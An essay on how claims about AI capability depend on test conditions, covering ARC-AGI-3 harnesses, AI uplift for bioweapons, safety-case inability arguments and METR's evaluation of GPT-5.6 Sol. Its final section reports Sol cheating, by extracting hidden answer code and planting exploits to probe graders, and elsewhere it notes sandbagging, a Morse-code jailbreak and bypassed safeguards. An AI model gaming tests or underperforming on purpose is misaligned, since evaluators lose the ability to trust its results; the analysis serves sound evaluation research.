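ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One reason it gives is that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

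ARC Prize says that Astra matched and surpassed people in action efficiency, because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure was measured with the adapter. OpenAI's announcement quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on "human parity" without mentioning the adapter.

### Comparable conditions and realistic ones

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. When the benchmark came out, its official leaderboard allowed no custom harnesses. The Decoder explained that the aim was to measure the model's intelligence and exclude that of the engineers who built a system for the task. In a test with Duke University, a hand-made harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness was built for, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

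This argument is much weaker against the adapter, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction in July. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings available to every developer. He concedes that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

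A common harness can also be unfair. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. A model with more training in writing notes would be at less of a disadvantage. The Decoder also raises the possibility that, in the July comparison of Sol with Opus 5, ARC Prize ran Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

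The case for the adapter is that it is closer to what customers use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex retain reasoning and use compaction, and that developers can turn on the same features. A ChatGPT subscriber is therefore buying an assembled system, although TNW contrasts the "assembled system" that scored 99.9% with the model on sale. The Standard score may be more informative for a developer whose software discards the reasoning. Neither test fully matches the products, which also give the model tools that ARC Prize turns off by default.

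### Whether memory is part of the model

Harding and Sharadin count a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across evaluations. ARC Prize varied context management, so by this rule it is not part of Astra, and the two scores describe one model in two set-ups. "Astra can match the human baseline on these games" is then true if the permitted set-ups include the adapter, and false if they include only the Standard harness. It would still be odd to credit the adapter with solving the games, since the model produced the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

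Someone who counts context management as part of the model will say that the Standard harness tests Astra with part of the model missing. A chess player who forgot her analysis after every move, and had only a list of the moves and a few notes, would play worse, and few people would take the result as a measure of her chess ability. On this view, the 62.7% measures a different skill, how well Astra copes with notes alone, which is useful when, for example, one worker has to take over another's job.

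OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% fails whether or not memory counts as part of the model. If it doesn't, the two scores were measured under different conditions. If it does, Sol's 7.8% also comes from a test with part of the model missing, and OpenAI should have run Sol with the adapter.

The choice also affects the comparison with people. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but its human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. In that respect the adapter is closer to the human test. But the testers had no scratch pad, and the Standard harness's notes serve as one.

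### Scores since September

ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result from then on and to label them. In late November, its testing policy still required it to do this and to declare any use of tools. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and every Astra run in the table exceeded that cap.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary of scores for all models, lists several other scores near the maximum. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Some other companies' models still scored much lower. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 2.55% in November.

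The summary gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each entry and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, evidently the adapter result, in the same column as Sol's 7.78% from the Standard harness. It is also unclear which later models ARC Prize has run with both an adapter and the Standard harness. If some of the scores near 100% came from the Standard harness, the strongest models have now saturated the test on that harness too. If they all came from adapters, Astra's 62.7% may still be close to the best Standard score.

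## Whether AI can help people make biological weapons

The disputes so far were about what a model could do, with more or less help from people and software. When people ask whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build, they mostly want to know what a person could do with a model. Their answers often run together three claims:

1. A model can answer questions that specialist virologists find hard.
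2. A novice does laboratory work better with a model than without one.
3. A well-resourced group with trained scientists gets further with a model than without one.

A model answers questions by itself, but the claims about the novice and the group are about what people can do with a model. Harding and Sharadin write this kind of claim as "U is able to do T using M", where U is a user, T is a task and M is a model. A model may be able to explain why an experiment failed and still be useless to a novice who can't describe what went wrong. An expert may still save time by using a model that makes many mistakes, if the expert notices them.

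Even if a person can do a task using an AI model, the model may not have helped. A trained biologist can grow cells while using a chatbot, but she could also grow them without one. Uplift studies therefore need a comparison group without the model, and their results depend on what that group has instead. That group usually has internet access, so the studies measure how much a model helps beyond search engines and online videos.

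### Questions that virologists find hard

In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested AI models and virologists on its Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions. About three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

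These results support the claim that models can answer specialists' questions, but a written test leaves out most of the work. The experts who averaged 22% can presumably still run experiments, because in a laboratory they can look at the cells, change something and try again. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that did well on the test, says the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. That model's score covers only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the version the report describes, so it isn't comparable with scores on the whole test.

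Novices using models score much lower on the test than models alone. The Hindustan Times reports that the novices averaged 28% in a study by Scale AI's research division. Models alone have scored 55% to 61%, but they were newer than the ones the novices used, which probably explains some of the gap. The rest may come from novices asking the wrong questions or rejecting correct answers.

The novices still did much better than novices who had no model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

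### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices also gain from AI in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all internet access. They randomly assigned 76 to work with AI tools blocked and 77 to work with the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

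Every participant had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show whether the models helped or hindered, since two more completions would have put the group with models ahead.

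People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8% managed with models and 55.3% without, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But these results aren't independent, because someone who fails at an early step can't reach the later ones.

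Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. So few people did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

### An interval that includes no effect and a doubling

Hong and colleagues also did a statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a novice is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a model as without one. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that if the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

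A ratio of 1 would mean that models make no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean that they double the success rate. The interval includes both. If 20% of novices would succeed at some task with only the internet, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with a model, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%. The low end would mean that the model made success less likely.

The trial therefore showed neither that models don't help nor that they raise success by 42%. But some values in the interval are more likely than others. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1, meaning that models help at least a little. It also indicates that very large effects, such as a fivefold increase, are unlikely, at least for these models and users.

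The researchers added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance. Its estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, which favours models even though slightly fewer people completed those tasks with models than without. This is possible because the analysis uses the results on every task to help estimate the effect on each one.

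The trial was easier in some ways than making a biological weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But participants worked only during the sessions and had little practice with the models, so people with more time and more skill at prompting might benefit more from them.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people attribute the gap between written tests and laboratory work to *tacit knowledge*, which is learned through practice and hard to get from text. The trial gives this some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

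In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with models to find out how much the bad advice mattered. They examined a task that began with choosing the right materials, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, 56 were originally counted as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This made it look as though most of them had failed at the manual work.

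But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the manual work could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

The higher figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right materials may also have done the manual work more carefully. Still, it weakens the view that tacit knowledge explains most of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that a new trial could show greater uplift, but they have not run one.

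Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that people's lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. They base this on their own and their colleagues' years of laboratory work rather than on a trial.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

The most detailed evidence about trained teams comes from a developer, Anthropic, whose *System Card* (June 2026) covers two products with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for the general public and has filters that detect requests related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant filters, and only vetted users can access it.

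Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, a filter is not part of the model, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two set-ups. The claim "It can't help with dangerous biology" may be true if the speaker assumes Fable 5's filters stay in place, and false if the speaker also counts Mythos 5 or a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered capabilities, but it doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority.

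For the Virology Capabilities Test, the reviews by outside experts and a trial with teams of planners, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model, not either product, and removed its safeguards against harmful requests. Its weights are different, so by the same rule it is another model. Anthropic expects the earlier version's relevant capabilities to be broadly similar to those of Mythos 5, but did not compare the two directly.

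### What trained teams gained

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

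Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. It judges that Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might reach CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the six teams had a specialist in plant disease. Each team could use Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than every team with one. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

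Anthropic takes this to suggest that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The estimate of the time saved also depends on the graders' judgement.

In the trial with the earlier version, five teams of three planned a catastrophic attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift for most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced original ideas and often went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before the launch, so it does not know whether they would work.

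Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with its judgement about CB-2, because a model can make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed without being able to replace the experts.

Anthropic later reached the same judgement about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to run more tests with human participants.

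### Which public statements are compatible

The main tests held very different things fixed:

| Condition | Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory trial | Anthropic's crop exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the task | A model alone | Novices | Biologists with doctorates, each with a skilled user of models |
| Models | From 2025 and 2026 | From mid-2025 | Mythos 5, from June 2026 |
| Time | Single questions | 39 sessions of four hours | 16 hours |
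| Safeguards | Off in Anthropic's test | Filters off | Relevant filters off |
| Task | Written answers | Physical laboratory work | A written plan |
| Comparison | Specialists | Novices with only the internet | Specialists with the same model |

"Models outperform virologists" and "models gave novices no significant advantage" are therefore both true, because the first is about a written test and the second is about finishing the core tasks in a laboratory. Two descriptions of the laboratory trial are also compatible. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that models gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure and that the results suggest a positive trend.

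SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from April, in which scientists who test chatbots for AI companies described alarming answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm.

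An answer can be alarming even if all the information in it is public, so Relman and the companies don't disagree about that. But the claim that the answers don't enable harm covers every user, including trained scientists, and none of the tests in the table supports a claim that broad. In June Anthropic itself wrote that its new model could help well-resourced attackers. That doesn't strictly contradict the companies' April statement, which was about the chatbots then on sale, with safeguards on, but anyone who took the statement to be about the technology in general would have been misled. SFist also reports that users have got past the safeguards with known tricks.

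Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that powerful AI could give malicious people of ordinary ability the means to kill millions. It objects that such warnings rest on limited evidence. The laboratory trial gives Amodei's warning little support, but it doesn't refute it, because the trial tested only models available during one summer and he is worried about what will happen "sooner or later".

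### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so we don't know how much a model like Mythos 5 would help a novice in a laboratory. Newer models score higher on written tests and apparently make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in 2025, so the estimate of 1.42 may now be too low. But the 2025 models also did well on written tests, and their scores were a poor guide to laboratory results.

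A repeat of the trial would need to include more people or give them more time. If 6.6% of novices complete the core tasks with only the internet, a standard calculation shows that each group would need about 350 people for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The original trial had fewer than 80 in each group.

A large effect on laboratory tasks would not raise the danger by the same factor, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

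## The difference between affirming and denying a capability

On the schema for capability claims, a model can do a task if it succeeds often enough in at least one permitted set-up, so a denial has to cover every permitted set-up. The AI companies' claim that their chatbots' answers don't enable real-world harm was hard to support for a similar reason. It covered every user, so a critic could refute it by finding one user whom the answers helped to do harm.

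### What follows from what

Let P be a set of permitted set-ups, and let P′ be a set that contains every set-up in P and perhaps others. For example, P might allow only default prompting, while P′ also allows expert prompts and tools.

1. If M can do T relative to P, then M succeeds often enough in some set-up in P; that set-up is also in P′, so M can do T relative to P′.
2. If M cannot do T relative to P′, then M succeeds often enough in no set-up in P′; every set-up in P is also in P′, so M cannot do T relative to P.

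Neither inference works in reverse. In the payroll example, M can find the faults if we permit expert prompts and tools, but not if we permit only default prompting.

No published work seems to state this proof for AI models, but Harding and Sharadin's procedure for testing a model ends with a similar rule. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under some set of background conditions, and lacks the ability if there is no such set. However, the procedure involves trying only "several" sets of conditions, which can show that a suitable set exists but can't rule out that one exists among the untested sets.

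Published claims are often much broader than the tests behind them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited over 18,000 papers that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. These claims generalise from one model in one set-up to all models in all set-ups. If the model had diagnosed patients well, that would have shown that AI can diagnose patients, at least in the sense that some AI system can. The imagined study's conclusion might still be true, and Gringras and Salahshoor note that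 they did not rerun any tests with better models.

### Limits of the proof

The proof assumes that the task, the success rule and the threshold stay the same. Letting models write programs for the Tower of Hanoi, for example, changed the task as well as the conditions. The threshold can also change unnoticed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one barely above zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one for reliable success. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts can't solve it reliably, but that doesn't mean it will never solve it.

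The subject also has to be the same model. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a company that changes the weights but keeps the product's name is selling a different model, so the March version's success at a task doesn't entail that the June version can do it. A claim that permits fine-tuning can cover M together with any copies that people train from its weights. M's success still proves that claim, because M itself is one of the permitted options.

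Another assumption is that success in one set-up is enough to show a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead counts a capability as present if a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts is far enough above a baseline. Suppose a model scores 90% with one prompt and 70% with another, for an average of 80%. Adding a third prompt, with which it scores 20%, lowers the average to 60%. If the threshold is 75%, the model no longer counts as having the capability once the third prompt is included.

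An ordering source can also break the entailment. On Kratzer's account, only the best-ranked worlds count, and holding fewer facts fixed may bring in better-ranked worlds that displace the old ones. Suppose M completes 80% of tax returns correctly in an elaborate harness built by an accounting firm, but only 10% in an ordinary chat window. The threshold is 50%, and the ordering source ranks worlds by how normal they are.

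An accountant at the firm holds fixed that M runs in the firm's harness. Every accessible world then includes the harness, so "M can complete tax returns" is true when he says it. A journalist holds only M's weights fixed. Worlds with the harness are still accessible to her, but worlds where people use the chat window are more normal, and M usually fails in those. The same sentence is therefore false when she says it, even though she holds fewer facts fixed, and her "M can't" doesn't entail the accountant's "M can't".

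The proof is still valid, but it requires every set-up in P to be in P′ too, and here the ranking excludes the firm's harness from the journalist's permitted set-ups. The two speakers can avoid the problem by naming the set-up. "M can complete tax returns in the firm's harness" is true whichever of them says it.

### What successes and failures show

In July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen reminded users of OpenAI's GPT-3 that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A wrong answer may be the fault of the prompt, and another prompt might get the right one. A discussion on the website MetaFilter, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), quoted Branwen's remark.

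A single right answer doesn't prove that a model can do a task, because the answer may be lucky or memorised. Reliable success is much better evidence. If a model succeeds in all five of five independent attempts, its success rate in that set-up is probably above 50%, since a model with a rate of 50% or less would do this at most about 3% of the time. It takes 59 successes in a row to show in the same way that the rate is above 95%.

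When testers try many prompts, one may do well by chance. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and each of forty prompts has a true success rate of 40%. The chance that at least one of them succeeds on five out of five attempts is about 34%. Before claiming that the model can do the task, the testers should run the winning prompt on new attempts.

Suppose a model fails in all of n independent attempts. If its success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, a model with a success rate of 3/n would fail every time in only about 5% of such tests. At 95% confidence, the failures therefore rule out rates above roughly 3/n.

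| Failures in a row | Approximate limit, 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |

The limit applies only to the set-up that produced the failures. Semgrep's eight failures with Claude Opus 4.6 on the whole FreeBSD file rule out success rates above about 31% with that prompt, but not with a different procedure. Opus did find the flaw with Vidoc Security's procedure. The attempts also have to be independent. At a temperature of zero, a hundred attempts with the same prompt provide little more evidence than one.

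Even a very low success rate can matter. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing a hundred times in a row, so a test of that size could easily miss the ability. But if a program can recognise a correct answer, someone can draw 300 answers from the model and submit a correct one. This is a different set-up from a single attempt, and it succeeds about 95% of the time.

Failures provide some evidence about set-ups that nobody has tried, and the evidence is stronger when the search was better. Suppose that before any testing there is an even chance that some practical prompt works. If the testers' search had an 80% chance of finding such a prompt if one exists, and they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 17%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that one exists falls only to about 44%.

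The asymmetry is also no reason to assume that a model can do whatever hasn't been ruled out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Arguments from inability

Developers sometimes have to defend a denial to show that a model is safe to release. They may do this in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that uses an *inability argument*, namely that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

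Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, it might help someone with no technical expertise attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
2. The developer examines at least the cases that need the least capability. If the model can't help with these, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
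3. For each case, the developer chooses test tasks, such as finding a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system, and sets a score that the model must not exceed.
4. The developer tests the model and gives evidence that the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance.

Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability, where a system can't do something even without safeguards, from control, where it can't do it with the existing safeguards in place. An inability claim that covers set-ups with and without safeguards entails the control claim, but the reverse doesn't hold, so evidence that the safeguards work is not evidence of inability.

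*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) overlooks this in a sample argument. It claims that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", on the grounds that training makes the system refuse disallowed requests across tested scenarios. But refusals in tested scenarios don't show what would happen if someone modified the system, and Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that further fine-tuning easily undoes this kind of training. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist of ways an inability argument can fail. One is equivocation, so it asks whether the developer has defined key terms and used them consistently, which developers could easily fail to do with "capable".

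### How to support a denial

One way to support a denial is to show that people with more skill and resources than the relevant attackers have tried and failed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a hypothetical *red team* (people who play the part of attackers) of 100 full-time contractors, who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists and are probably more skilled, so if they can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

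The red team's failure to find an effective prompt is evidence that attackers won't find one either, but it doesn't show that none exists. Attackers can use only the prompts they find. They are like Lizzie, in the example by Mandelkern and colleagues, who could press the winning button but didn't know which one it was.

The argument is weaker when the attackers could be anyone. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community. Members of the public also try things that testers didn't think of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes how people discovered only after a system's release that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. The paper concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

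Developers don't always explain how their testing compares with what attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this point. The company listed methods such as fine-tuning and tool use, but didn't explain why they were thorough enough or relate them to the efforts of likely attackers.

A developer can also leave a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because attackers may have methods or data that testers lack, such as a government's secret database of vulnerabilities. If a score of 60% would be dangerous, the developer might require the model to stay below 40%, which allows for methods that raise its score by up to 20 points. The right size for the margin is hard to know because these gains vary widely. Changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than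 10 points and raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

Methods keep improving, so a denial about the future also requires a forecast of those methods. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers watch public leaderboards for new techniques, and Redwood Research suggests that developers repeat their tests as techniques improve. Repeating the tests helps only if the developer can still act on the results. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A denial about an open-weight model therefore has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

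Anyone who denies a capability because a model failed a test also assumes that the model cooperated. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that a model underperforming on purpose can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability.

Some denials don't depend on tests. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, nobody can get six pairs across with a boat that holds three, so no prompt will help a model do it. A model with no outside information also can't reliably guess a long, newly generated random password. But these arguments also assume certain conditions. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks in one answer, but a harness that asks for one move at a time removes that obstacle. Such arguments are also little help in ruling out most dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers, because some people can already do them.

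### Whether unlimited training makes "can" trivial

Unlimited training could turn M into any better model with the same architecture. Someone may therefore object that the schema makes "can" trivial, because we would learn nothing about M from the claim "M can do T".

The objection shows that such claims need a limit on how much training they allow, but not that the schema is wrong. Allowing unlimited training makes "can" nearly useless because it holds too little fixed, whereas Lewis's fatalist made the word useless by holding too much fixed. Some things would still be impossible, since no amount of training would help a model guess the random password.

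Prompts raise the same problem, because a prompt can contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that merely get a model to repeat information from the user, because a model doing that isn't "trying" to do the task. Testers can similarly control for training by using problems whose answers weren't in the training data. This rules out memorised answers, but not new skills learned in training.

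One response is to count only capabilities that a model can show without further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs training to acquire it. This distinction is easy to apply but probably too strict. Brief training made Tsui's small Llama model much better at correcting mistakes in its own output, and it would be odd to say that the ability had been absent before.

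A claim is more informative if it states a training budget, as in "can do T after a day's training on one computer". Such a claim may be true of one model and false of another, even if both would eventually reach the threshold.

Whether releasing M would help attackers depends on how M compares with the models they already have. Suppose it would cost them $5 million to train the best available model to do T, but only $50,000 to train M to do it. Releasing M would then make T much cheaper for them. If training M also cost $5 million, its release would make little difference to them, even though "M can do T" would still be true if that much training is allowed. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it adversarially fine-tuned GPT-OSS before releasing it.

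## Disagreements that remain once the conditions are stated

Two people who spell out the conditions behind their claims, including the training budget, often find that they agree. If they still disagree, it helps to know whether they disagree about the model, what counts as success, or how people should use the word "can".

### Banning the disputed word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) sets out a test for telling disputes about words from other disputes. In one of its examples, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it, because it always faces him.

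Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression means. This includes expressions whose meaning depends on context. If one person says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning for an academic, and another says that he isn't, meaning for a basketball player, their dispute is verbal. Disputes about "can" may be verbal in the same way.

His test has three steps:

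1. Ban the suspect word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the banned words that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would settle the original question the same way.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it isn't verbal too, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it almost certainly was.

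The exception is a word for a notion so basic that no other words can express it. Chalmers suggests that for some philosophers of free will, what a person could have done is such a notion. This seems less of a problem for language models, because most of what people want to know is how often a model succeeds in particular set-ups. We still need "would" to talk about set-ups that nobody has tried.

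Suppose one person cites Shinn and colleagues to show that GPT-3.5 can correct its reasoning, and another cites Huang and colleagues to show that it can't. If they stop using "can", "able" and "self-correct", the first says accuracy rose when a program sent only the wrong answers back to the model, and the second says it fell without the program. Each can accept the other's sentence, so the dispute was verbal. But if the first person also thinks a better prompt would have raised accuracy without the program, they disagree about something an experiment could settle. Because the same sentence can start either kind of dispute, Chalmers classifies a dispute as verbal or not relative to the people having it.

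The dispute over Claude Mythos was only partly about words. Much of it disappears if we ban "can", "find" and "detect", because nobody denies that eight small models described the FreeBSD flaw when given only the faulty function, or that Mythos reported it after scanning hundreds of files. The question that remains unsettled is whether a cheap, fine-tuned model in a very good scanner would report about as many unknown flaws as Mythos.

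Differences in meaning can also hide a disagreement. A developer and a regulator may both say that a model can't help anyone make a weapon, but the developer means with its filters on, and the regulator means even with them off. They won't discover the difference until somebody removes the filters.

People can be too quick to dismiss a dispute as verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that anyone who says this of a philosophical debate has a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. Researchers who have spent months on an experiment deserve the same caution. The best evidence that they don't disagree is that both sides accept the sentences that replace the disputed one.

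### Three estimates from one set of attempts

People sometimes agree about everything a model did but disagree about whether it did the task. Much depended on this question in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and recording how consistently it completes each one. If a model completed 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks, its horizon would be eight hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends running.

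Sol often cheated, by which METR (2026) means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests that would grade its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

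METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see why the estimates come in this order, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails in 4 and cheats in 10. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If we discard the cheating attempts, it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The first rate suggests a horizon shorter than 16 hours, and the other two suggest a longer one.

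METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. Its usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, about the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. But this assumes the model would have failed every task it cheated on, when it might have solved some honestly. The estimate also depends on METR noticing the cheating, since undetected cheating counts as success.

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the data hardly limit the answer. The third estimate is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Both higher estimates are extrapolations, since the longest tasks take people about a day.

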